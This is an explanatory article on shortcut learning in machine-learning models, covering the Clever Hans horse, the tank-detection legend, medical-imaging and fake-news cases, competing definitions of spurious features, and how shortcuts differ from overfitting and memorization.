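# Shortcut learning in trained models

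## Clever Hans and how trained models are tested

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a trained model gets right answers by relying on a cue its makers did not intend, and makes mistakes when that cue no longer matches the right answer. A program may identify cows in photographs by the grass they stand on, or pneumonia in chest X-rays by marks left by the hospital that took them. Researchers have found shortcut learning in systems that handle text, images, sound, molecules and games, and psychologists had seen it in animals long before. The example researchers cite most often is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin.

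### The horse and the controls

Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher. By 1904, von Osten had spent four years teaching him as one would teach a child, using wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who eventually explained the horse's performance, describes the daily show in *Clever Hans* (1911). Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. Asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He gave the factors of 28, told the date and the time, spelled words by tapping out the row and place of each letter on the chart, and indicated which note to drop from a discord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a thirteen- or fourteen-year-old child.

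People had reasons to believe that Hans could think. Von Osten charged no fee. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, including a zoologist named Schillings who had arrived a sceptic, and it seemed unlikely that they were all colluding. The problems were too many and too varied for Hans to have practised each one. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, divided up the task of watching von Osten's head, eyes, right hand and left hand for signals. They saw none. In their report, they ruled out tricks and unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". They did not say that Hans could think, though much of the public took the report that way.

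Stumpf then began proper experiments, which Pfungst conducted from 13 October to 29 November. If Hans worked out the answers himself, it should not have mattered whether the questioner knew them. Pfungst showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see, and mixed these trials with others in which the questioner knew the number, so that a tired or sulky horse could not account for a difference. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men knew the sum.

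The answers therefore came from the people, and Pfungst next tested which sense Hans used to get them. He fitted the horse with large blinders, which Hans strained to see around. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of 35 trials when he certainly could not. With the smaller blinders that von Osten had supplied first, nobody could tell in more than a third of the trials whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner, and he was right in 72% of those doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual sign.

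Pfungst found the sign by watching von Osten. After setting a problem, a questioner bent forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans started to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner relaxed and their head jerked up, usually by no more than about a millimetre, and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this, and Pfungst did it himself for some time before he noticed. Later, in the laboratory, he took the horse's role, tapping with his hand while people concentrated on a number, and 23 of 25 made the same movements.

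The movement accompanied right answers, but this did not prove that Hans used it, so Pfungst deliberately made it at the wrong moment. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the 20th tap, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the 14th tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials had the same result. Bending forward without asking anything was enough to start Hans tapping.

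Much of the Clever Hans case carries over to machine learning. Hans answered about nine in ten new questions correctly, and nobody cheated, but he relied on a cue that von Osten had neither intended nor noticed. According to Stumpf, von Osten had rewarded right answers with bread and carrots, and over the years the horse had come to attend to whatever told him when to stop. These rewards reinforced watching the questioner's head as much as doing arithmetic. The exhibitions could not separate the two either, because the questioner nearly always knew the answer, so a horse that watched heads would do as well as one that calculated. On the few occasions when the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans did badly, and his admirers said that the sensitive animal had noticed the questioner's ignorance and lost respect.

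### Training sets, test sets and the i.i.d. assumption

Suppose a developer wants a program to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. She collects 1,000 photographs, half of each animal, and gives each one a *label*, which is the right answer for that photograph. A *feature* is any property of a photograph that the program can compute and use, such as the brightness of one corner, the amount of green, or the outline of a hump. *Training* means running the program on labelled photographs and repeatedly adjusting its many internal values so that its outputs match the labels more often. The result is a decision rule, a mapping from photographs to answers. The developer never writes this rule down, and if the program is a large neural network, she cannot simply read the rule from the trained program.

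A program that had stored all 1,000 photographs would score perfectly on them but be useless on new ones. To test for this, the developer picks 200 at random before training starts and keeps them back. The remaining 800 are the *training set*, the 200 are the held-out *test set*, and the program's *accuracy* is the share of test photographs it gets right. That figure means little until she compares it with chance. With two equally common animals, guessing scores 50%. If nine photographs in ten showed cows, a program that always answered "cow" would score 90%. Pfungst reasoned the same way when he attributed the horse's few successes with questioners who didn't know the answer to chance.

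Choosing the test photographs at random makes them *independent and identically distributed* (*i.i.d.*) with the training photographs, which means that each photograph is drawn separately from the same source by the same procedure. If that assumption holds, accuracy on the 200 test photographs is a fair estimate of accuracy on further photographs from that source, but not of accuracy on photographs from anywhere else. *Distribution shift* occurs when a model is used on data from a different source, or from the same source after it has changed.

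Suppose 95% of the cows in a developer's photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on something else. The rule "answer cow if the background is green" will score about 95% on both the training set and the test set. Enlarging the test set to a million photographs would only reduce the margin of error. The rule would score 50%, which is chance, on a collection in which half the cows and half the camels stand on grass. It would score 5% on a collection with the original proportions reversed, where most of the cows are on beaches and most of the camels are in parks. A rule based on the animal's shape would do about equally well on all three collections, but its score on the developer's own test set could be the same as the grass rule's.

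In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe networks that classify cows well on pasture but fail on a cow at the beach, and a network that may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. To catch such shortcuts, they recommend *out-of-distribution* tests, which use examples that differ systematically from the training data. Pfungst ran a test of this kind when he had Hans questioned by someone who didn't know the answer, so that the arithmetic stayed the same but the questioner's head movements no longer indicated the right number.

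### The tank legend and some documented cases

Teachers of machine learning have long made the same point with a story about tanks. In a 2008 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, then trained the network on half of them. It classified the other half without error, but when the Pentagon tried it on its own photographs, the results were no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky added that he had never tracked down an original source.

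The experiment in which a neural network supposedly learned to detect tanks from an irrelevant cue in the photographs probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, who spent years looking for the story's source, concludes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that it is folklore. The printed versions go back to 1992 and contradict each other on almost every point, including whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether they stood in sun or under cloud, and whether the giveaway was the sky, the shadows or an accident in developing the film. None can be traced to a report of the experiment. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert retold it without calling it that in a book the same year. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* describes a separate search, which found a dataset that looked like the original but was inconsistent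 with the 1992 article.

Branwen suggests a likely origin for the rumour. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had stood up to object that the picture with tanks was sunny and the picture without them was cloudy, but he did not say that anyone had confirmed this. Branwen makes a reasonable guess that the speakers were from a team at the company Philco-Ford, which was working on tanks in aerial photographs at about that time. That team's system may not have had the fault, because it used a processing step that removes overall brightness. The Army then classified the team's final reports, so nobody could answer the rumour.

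There are attributed cases of shortcut learning, so the evidence for it does not depend on the legend. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insect in vials of alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The trained classifier was surprisingly good, but a saliency map (an image showing which parts of a picture most affect the output) revealed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects. In a competition to identify fish from photographs taken on fishing boats, one entrant's network succeeded almost at once, then failed on the validation set used to judge submissions because it had been predicting the fish from the particular boat. Geirhos and colleagues recount the pneumonia case, in which a model learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible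 on the scan. Some hospitals have far more pneumonia cases than others, so the model could guess fairly well from the hospital alone. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) brought the horse's name into this literature. According to Branwen's summary, one of the paper's classifiers recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark. A neural network tested on the same image collection relied on the right parts of the picture instead, so models do not always use an available cue. The famous examples need some care, though. The much-repeated classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background was real, but its makers had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

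Writers disagree about how much shortcut learning matters in practice. Branwen accepts that biased datasets are real but thinks the tank story exaggerates the problem. Developers now routinely standardise or randomly vary the brightness of training images, they usually start from networks already trained on a million or more varied pictures, and tests on ordinary held-out data exposed most of the documented cases. This argument is persuasive for a network that learns the weather from average brightness, but less persuasive for shortcut learning in general, since varying the brightness of an X-ray does not remove a metal token from the image. Geirhos and colleagues argue that very large datasets still contain cues that models can use as shortcuts, some almost invisible to the human eye.

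### How the pattern got its name

The same 2020 article, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, established "shortcut learning" as the common term. It argued that many separate failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, and defined shortcuts, roughly, as decision rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail the out-of-distribution one. It opens with an ambitious comparison to the time before Newton, when people thought tides, planetary orbits and falling objects were largely unrelated.

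Geirhos and colleagues listed existing names for what they grouped under shortcut learning. The list included three terms from machine learning: *learning under covariate shift*, where the inputs in use are distributed differently from those in training; *anti-causal learning*, where a model predicts a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms; and *dataset bias*, the systematic quirks of a collection. It also included the tank legend, the Clever Hans effect, *unintended cue learning* from comparative psychology, and *surface learning* from education research, which is rote study that earns good marks on a multiple-choice exam. Other names were also in use. *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, mentions shortcuts alongside Hector Levesque's phrase "cheap tricks", and *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* borrows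 Sturm's word "horse" for a system that only appears to solve its problem.

Researchers still use the name "Clever Hans" alongside "shortcut learning". *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review that covers models from medical imaging to language, uses both, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers seldom define Clever Hans behaviour formally but that it fits the definition of a shortcut. The older names are not all synonyms, however. Covariate shift and dataset bias describe the data, while the Clever Hans effect describes what a learner has done with the data. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on data biased by watermarked horse pictures, and only one relied on the watermark.

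## What makes a decision rule a shortcut

Models trained on the same data can learn different rules, so a definition of a shortcut has to cover the rules as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by starting with every possible decision rule and adding one requirement at a time until only the intended rule is left.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues use the example of a network that has to tell a picture of a star from a picture of a moon. They sort the possible decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every rule that turns a picture into an answer, including useless ones such as "answer star if there is a white pixel", which always gives the same answer because both shapes contain white pixels. Within it is the set of rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these fail an i.i.d. test, which uses new pictures from the same source, and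 Geirhos and colleagues say that these rules use *overfitting features*. A smaller set contains the rules that also pass the i.i.d. test, and the smallest contains the intended rule, which keeps working when conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but is outside the smallest set.

Geirhos and colleagues drew one shape on each 200-by-200-pixel picture. In the 4,000 training pictures, stars appeared only in the top right and bottom left quarters, and moons only in the top left and bottom right. The moons were also smaller than the stars. A network could therefore classify the training pictures correctly by at least three rules: use the shape's outline, count the white pixels, or use the shape's location. It could not learn from the pictures or their labels which rule its makers wanted.

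They trained two networks and then tested them on 2,000 pictures in which either shape could appear anywhere. One was *fully connected*, meaning each unit in its first layer has a separate connection to every pixel, so a star in one corner and the same star in another are quite different inputs. It scored 100% in training and 51.0% on the test, about chance. The other was *convolutional*. It slid the same small filters across the whole picture and averaged their outputs over all positions, which discards most of the information about where the shape was. It scored 100% both in training and on the test.

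The location rule is not simple in the everyday sense, because it depends on both how high the shape is in the picture and which side it is on. It was easy for one network design and hard for another. The convolutional network's perfect score does not prove that it recognised shapes, because the test moved the shapes without changing their sizes, and a network that counted white pixels would have scored just as well. Geirhos and colleagues point out that randomising the sizes would expose such a rule. Adapting a principle from animal psychology, they advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. An out-of-distribution test can show that a rule is not the intended one, but passing it shows only that the rule still works after that particular change.

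### Relevant features

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a shortcut by what a model uses, not by where it fails. In a task, the model must predict a target, such as the type of bird in a photograph, from a set of input features. Some of those features are *relevant*, meaning they solve the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other input feature is *spurious*, whether it exists in the world or only in the sample. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

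The paper's running example is a collection of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, in which the waterbirds mostly have water behind them. The background is spurious if the task is to classify each bird by its own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to classify it by its habitat, in which case the bird's characteristics are spurious. A model that relies on the background would do what its makers wanted only in the second case, even if the photographs and the model were identical in both.

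This definition does not depend on the strength of the correlation. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) defined a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, and gave the example of an attribute that appears in more than one class. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect. The objection is sound, because location predicted the label perfectly in the star-and-moon training pictures and was still the wrong thing to learn.

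The two definitions can also differ on a model that never fails. Suppose a classifier identifies birds by the background, and every bird it is ever shown is in its usual habitat. It is taking a shortcut according to *Navigating Shortcuts*, but Geirhos and colleagues' definition applies only if there is some test it would fail, such as a picture of a duck in a car park.

Dividing features into relevant and irrelevant works badly for language, though it works well for image backgrounds. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares two features that researchers had called spurious. One is a director's name in a film review, such as "Spielberg", which can be replaced with another name without changing whether the review is favourable. The other is the word "not" in a task where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Nobody can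 do that task while ignoring "not", but a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees the word is taking a shortcut.

Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits the context would change an example's label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example without a given label would give it that label. The director's name scores low on both, while "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that a strict reading of this definition makes almost every feature of language spurious, because context can change the effect of nearly any word.

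Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a proposal that in language understanding, every simple correlation between a single input feature and the label is spurious. That seems too strong, since the right answer does depend on whether a sentence contains "not". A model that relies on "not" alone goes wrong because it ignores the rest of the sentence. An intended rule therefore has to specify how features combine as well as which ones count. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Texture is a real property of animals, and the mistake is to treat it as the whole definition.

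### Whose intention counts

Both definitions depend on what somebody intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have clear expectations. This is true of stars and moons, but less clearly true of a medical scan or a job application.

One response is to define shortcuts without referring to intentions. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. They find three approaches in use: a shortcut is a feature that fails under distribution shift, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. In their own definition, a *core feature* divides the examples exactly as the correct labels do. To compare two features, they take pairs of examples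 that differ in one feature and match in the other. One feature is a shortcut relative to another if, among pairs with the same label, differences in the first do more to make the model give different answers than differences in the second.

They then prove that if a core feature exists and a model's accuracy is above zero but below 100%, the model has a shortcut feature. This makes the definition too broad for most purposes. A classifier that misread a single blurred photograph would count as having a shortcut, so the term would no longer distinguish the grass rule from ordinary error. The definition also still depends on intention, because somebody had to choose the "correct" labels.

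Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, instead examined which standards researchers apply in practice. They searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and read 65 closely to develop categories. Their final set contained 287 papers. The most common standard was *generalizability* (44% of papers), that a model should use correlations that hold on unseen data. It was followed by *relevance* to the task (36%); *harmfulness* (28%), that a model should avoid correlations that do social or ethical harm; and *human-likeness* (18%), that a model should use the correlations a person would use. A paper could invoke more than one standard.

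Only 12 papers, or 4%, used the causal definition that is standard in statistics. Sorting papers this way takes judgement, and another pair of readers would probably get somewhat different percentages, but they would be very unlikely to find a majority using it. Researchers have good reasons to avoid the causal definition, since models seldom have the data to establish causes and a non-causal correlation can be stable and useful. For example, Bell and Wang observe that the brightness of the night predicts the tides because both depend on the moon.

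### The X-ray model that recognised hospitals

Bell and Wang illustrate the four standards with the pneumonia model that detected which hospital an X-ray came from. The model comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

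Zech and colleagues measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by which of the two hospitals they had attended, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861. When tested on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other.

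These figures suggest that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, and a further experiment gives much stronger evidence. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same total number of pneumonia cases, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, so that the hospital did not predict the disease, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, so that the hospital strongly predicted it, the network scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.641 on images from Indiana.

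The metal token that radiology technicians place on a patient to mark left or right has a smaller part in the study than in most retellings. The images that highlighted it came from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to name the hospital. Ye and colleagues write instead that pneumonia networks relied on these tokens, and Bell and Wang give much the same account. The hospital network was right about more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, and even it did not need the token. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. There is good evidence that the pneumonia network exploited which hospital an X-ray came from, but not that it used the token to do so.

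All four standards count against this model, for different reasons that call for different repairs:

- By the relevance standard, the fault is that a hospital's identity is not a sign of disease in the lungs. Cropping out the token would not fix this, because most of the image gives the hospital away.
- By the generalizability standard, the fault is the drop in Indiana. Equalising the rates of pneumonia in the training data removed the drop, though it did not show that the network had begun to look at lungs.
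- By the human-likeness standard, the fault is that a radiologist would not read an X-ray in this way. Zech and colleagues note that doctors also diagnose pneumonia from the patient's history and symptoms, so a model that looked only at lungs would not work as doctors do either.
- By the harmfulness standard, what matters is how many patients would get a wrong diagnosis and what would happen to them, which an AUC does not reveal.

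### Where the standards disagree

The evidence is more mixed for a model that detects *pneumothorax*, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, had a radiologist review the mistakes of a network trained on the NIH images. Many of the cases it had missed were patients without drains. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Four in five of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected treated cases, which are usually benign, rather than untreated ones, which can be fatal.

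Models use this cue in data from more than one hospital. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, in both datasets it examined, models were more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had the condition. Zech and colleagues had expected something similar, writing that models which exploit common medical practice "may even generalize well" and still be of little clinical use. If the test is accuracy on the archives of another hospital that uses drains in the same way, such a model may be acceptable, but it fails a test based on harm because it does worst on the patients who most need a diagnosis. Comparing the model with a radiologist gives no clear answer, since a radiologist who saw a drain would also infer a pneumothorax, but would not take the absence of a drain as reassurance.

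Bell and Wang give an example from outside medicine. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive than other comments, and this pattern is stable. A detector that learns it may therefore do well on new data while flagging innocent uses of "gay" or "lesbian". The correlation generalizes but causes harm, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on which criterion is used, and measuring accuracy further would not settle that.

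### Naming the shift

Even when judged by generalizability, the chest drain is a good cue in some settings, such as another hospital's archive, and a bad one in others, such as an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has treated them. Bell and Wang point out that no rule can generalize to every distribution. For any correlation, one can describe data in which it fails, so requiring unlimited generalization would make all correlations spurious. Even an intended rule can fail, since the outline rule would score zero if someone swapped the labels "star" and "moon".

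A claim that a correlation is spurious is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which distribution shifts it covers. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify them. Phrases such as "natural distribution shifts" leave unclear whether the new photographs come from another city or another continent, and a rule might still work after one of these shifts but not the other.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives an example of a complete claim about a shortcut. Its definition names a training distribution and a deployment distribution, and divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the right answer beyond what the core part provides in training, but adds none in deployment. The same feature can therefore be spurious for one use of a model and not for another.

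Tanaka and colleagues applied this to models that predict which of two computer programs will be better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both programs use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the scale without changing the order doesn't affect how they search. The researchers stretched the scale at random and measured how well the predictions held up, using *R²*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. A model that used all the available features fell from 0.85 to 0.23, while a model restricted to features that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 both times. The choice of shift has an objective basis here because one can prove that the right answers stay the same, but nobody can prove anything comparable about hospitals.

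### One phenomenon or many

The definitions so far concern single rules. Geirhos and colleagues' larger claim, that many failures of deep learning are one problem, rests on an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. Most datasets contain cues that predict the label without being part of the intended rule, and collecting more data rarely gets rid of them.
2. Training rewards a network for telling the classes apart in its data by any features that suffice. It does not require the network to use everything that defines an object.
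3. Of the rules that suffice, the network learns the one that is easiest for it, which depends on its architecture, its training data, the measure of error it minimises and the procedure for minimising it.
4. An i.i.d. test contains the same cues as the training data, so the rule passes.
5. When conditions change, the rule works only if its features survive the change, and otherwise it fails in ways that surprise anyone who had assumed it was the intended rule.
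6. Failures of this kind occur in image recognition, language processing, game-playing agents and automated decisions about people.

They conclude that these failures are connected, and that researchers in separate fields would make faster progress by treating them as one problem.

Much of this is well supported. When Zech and colleagues changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between hospitals, the network's reliance on the hospital changed too. The weakest step is the claim that networks learn whichever rule is easiest, because unless ease can be measured beforehand, whatever a network learns will count as the easiest rule after the fact. The star-and-moon experiment does offer a prediction, since averaging over positions ought to make location hard to learn, and the convolutional network did not rely on it. For realistic networks, though, Geirhos and colleagues say that the interaction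 of training method and architecture is poorly understood. Their comparison with Newton is therefore generous, since his law can be used to calculate the size of the tides and the period of an orbit, while no known law predicts which cue a large network will rely on.

Two failures that both fit the 2020 description can also need different remedies. Joshi and colleagues tested methods that remove a spurious feature from a model's internal representation of a sentence. The methods work for irrelevant features, such as a punctuation mark that happens to go with one label, but they significantly reduce performance when the feature is necessary, such as the word "not".

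*Adversarial examples* are a borderline case. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. Geirhos and colleagues say they can be interpreted "at least partly" as a consequence of shortcut learning, because the alterations change faint patterns that do help to predict the label in ordinary photographs. Nobody intended the network to use these patterns, and they pass the i.i.d. test. But they may also keep working in photographs from new places and new cameras, and fail only when someone searches for a change that defeats the network. Whether they are shortcuts then depends on whether the relevant shifts include deliberate attacks. Fragility under tiny changes cannot be the general definition of a shortcut, because a network may also rely on something large, such as grass that fills half a photograph, which no invisible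 change will remove.

Backdoors are an easier case. An attacker adds a few pictures with a small coloured patch to the training data, all labelled "horse", and the trained network then classifies any picture with the patch as a horse. *Navigating Shortcuts* treats the patch as a spurious correlation planted on purpose, which seems right, since the cue is in the training data and the model uses it.

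It is less clear whether biased hiring tools rely on shortcuts. Amazon developed a program to rate job applicants from their résumés, and it favoured men. According to Geirhos and colleagues, removing the applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. They link "some—but not all" problems of unfair automated decisions to shortcut learning. That qualification matters in the Amazon case because descriptions of it differ in emphasis. Geirhos and colleagues emphasise that the model learned from past human decisions, while Bell and Wang emphasise that most of the résumés came from men.

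If the recruiters had judged fairly but few women had applied, a model that marked women down would be relying on an accident of the sample, which is clearly a shortcut. If the recruiters had favoured men, the labels themselves were biased. A model that reproduced the recruiters' decisions would then have learned exactly what the labels specified, and it would pass both an i.i.d. test and a test at any other firm whose recruiters shared the preference. One can still call its rule a shortcut on the grounds that the makers wanted to find people who would do the job well, but then the labels never measured what the makers wanted, and no choice of features would have fixed that.

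*Navigating Shortcuts* notes that the reasons for rejecting such historical biases may differ from those for ignoring a background, but that the technical differences are small, so methods for removing one can often help with the other. Geirhos and colleagues go further and call it a shortcut strategy when a model fits the majority group and leaves high error rates for everyone else. This stretches the term, because a network can do badly on faces that were rare in its training data even if it relies on no unintended cue.

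## How shortcuts differ from overfitting, label noise and memorization

A model can make mistakes without having taken a shortcut. It may have learned quirks of its training examples or learned from wrong labels. These problems need different fixes, but we often cannot tell them apart by ordinary accuracy alone. Suppose we again have cow and camel photographs, now 1,000 of each animal, with 950 cows on grass and 50 on sand, and 950 camels on sand and 50 on grass.

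### Which test exposes which fault

*Overfitting* means doing well on the training data and clearly worse on new data from the same source. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores all 2,000 photographs with their labels and can only guess at new ones. An i.i.d. test is enough to reveal overfitting.

The grass rule does not overfit by this definition, because it scores about 95% both in training and on new photographs from the same source. Only a test with a different mix of backgrounds exposes it.

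*Label noise* is a fault in the data in which some of the recorded labels are wrong. Suppose someone swaps 5% of the labels at random in both the training and test sets. A program that recognised every animal by its shape would then score 95% against the recorded labels and 100% against the true ones. To discover this, someone has to recheck the photographs and correct the labels. The pattern of mistakes is also a clue, because the shape rule's apparent errors fall on all backgrounds alike, while the grass rule's errors are all cows on sand and camels on grass.

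*Memorization* concerns single examples. A model has memorized a photograph if it labels it correctly only because that photograph was in the training set. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) measures this by how much the probability a model gives to an example's label drops when the example is left out of training. For the lookup table, the probability drops from 1 to 0.5, so every photograph scores 0.5. For the grass rule, leaving out one cow on grass changes nothing, so the score is 0. If a model relied on grass but had memorized one cow on sand, that photograph would score 1, because without it the model would have answered "camel".

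The table includes two mixed cases, in which a model applies a rule and also memorizes the 100 training photographs that the rule gets wrong.

| What the model does | Training photos | New photos, same source | Backgrounds balanced | Backgrounds reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises shape, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looks up stored photos | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Relies on grass | 95% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
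| Recognises shape, 5% of labels flipped | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Recognises shape, stores 100 flipped labels | 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Relies on grass, stores 100 exceptions | 100% | 95% | 50% | 5% |

The rows with flipped labels show scores against the recorded labels. Against the true labels, both models in those rows would score 100% on new photographs. A developer who saw only the training and i.i.d. scores could not tell a model that had learned shapes and memorized some wrong labels from one that had learned grass and memorized some exceptions.

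### More data and validation sets

Overfitting depends on coincidences, which become rarer as the data grow. A dataset might have ten photographs, five each of two animals, and 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about ten of them will. With 20 photographs, the chance falls to about one in a million, and probably none will match. The extra photographs would leave fewer false patterns for a learner to find, although they wouldn't help a learner that only stored its examples in a lookup table.

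Grass predicts "cow" for a lasting reason, so it matches about 95% of the labels however many photographs the collection holds. Expanding the collection from 2,000 photographs to 200,000 would raise the number of exceptions from 100 to 10,000 but leave their proportion unchanged. The developer needs different data, such as more photographs of cows on beaches.

Developers usually set aside another part of the data, called a *validation set*, to choose between versions of a model. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, recommends stopping training when the validation score starts to fall, because that is a sign of overfitting. Learning to rely on grass doesn't lower the validation score, because the validation photographs have the same backgrounds as the training ones.

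Validation can even favour the shortcut. If many of the animals were distant or half hidden, the best shape rule might score only 90%, and a developer who chose by validation score would pick the grass rule. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can reduce error on data like the training data.

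In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found a large failure that validation missed. The study used about 45,000 news articles from a popular dataset for training fake-news detectors. All the real articles came from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets, so a model could separate them by house style. The language model DistilBERT reached a validation F1 score of 0.9995. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fakes that the model flags. When Verma trained the model on some topics and tested it on others, keeping the proportion of fakes comparable, it scored 0.689. Training on older articles and testing on newer ones, a common way to make a test more realistic, did not expose the problem in a simpler model. The publishers' styles had hardly changed over the period.

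### What pure memorization looks like

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether ordinary image networks could memorize their training data. They took CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random class, so the pictures no longer predicted the labels. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still got every training picture right, but it scored 9.8% on the test pictures, about what guessing would achieve. When trained on the true labels without the usual precautions against overfitting, the same network also scored 100% on the training pictures, but it scored 85.8% on the test pictures.

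Perfect training accuracy is not evidence that a network has found a pattern. A very large training set does not prevent memorization. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned the pattern that remained in the data and memorized the random labels.

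Memorization can be harmless or even useful. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) reports that networks memorize mislabelled pictures and outliers, but also rare examples that make them more accurate on similar test pictures. A network that memorizes the only photograph of an unusual breed of cow may recognise the next cow of that breed. Bayat and colleagues fitted models to a curve whose training values contained random errors. One model learned the curve and used incidental details of each example to reproduce the errors, so its predictions for new examples stayed close to the truth. Another model, which had no incidental details to use, learned a distorted curve that passed through every wrong value, and it did badly on new examples.

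### Relying on a shortcut and memorizing the exceptions

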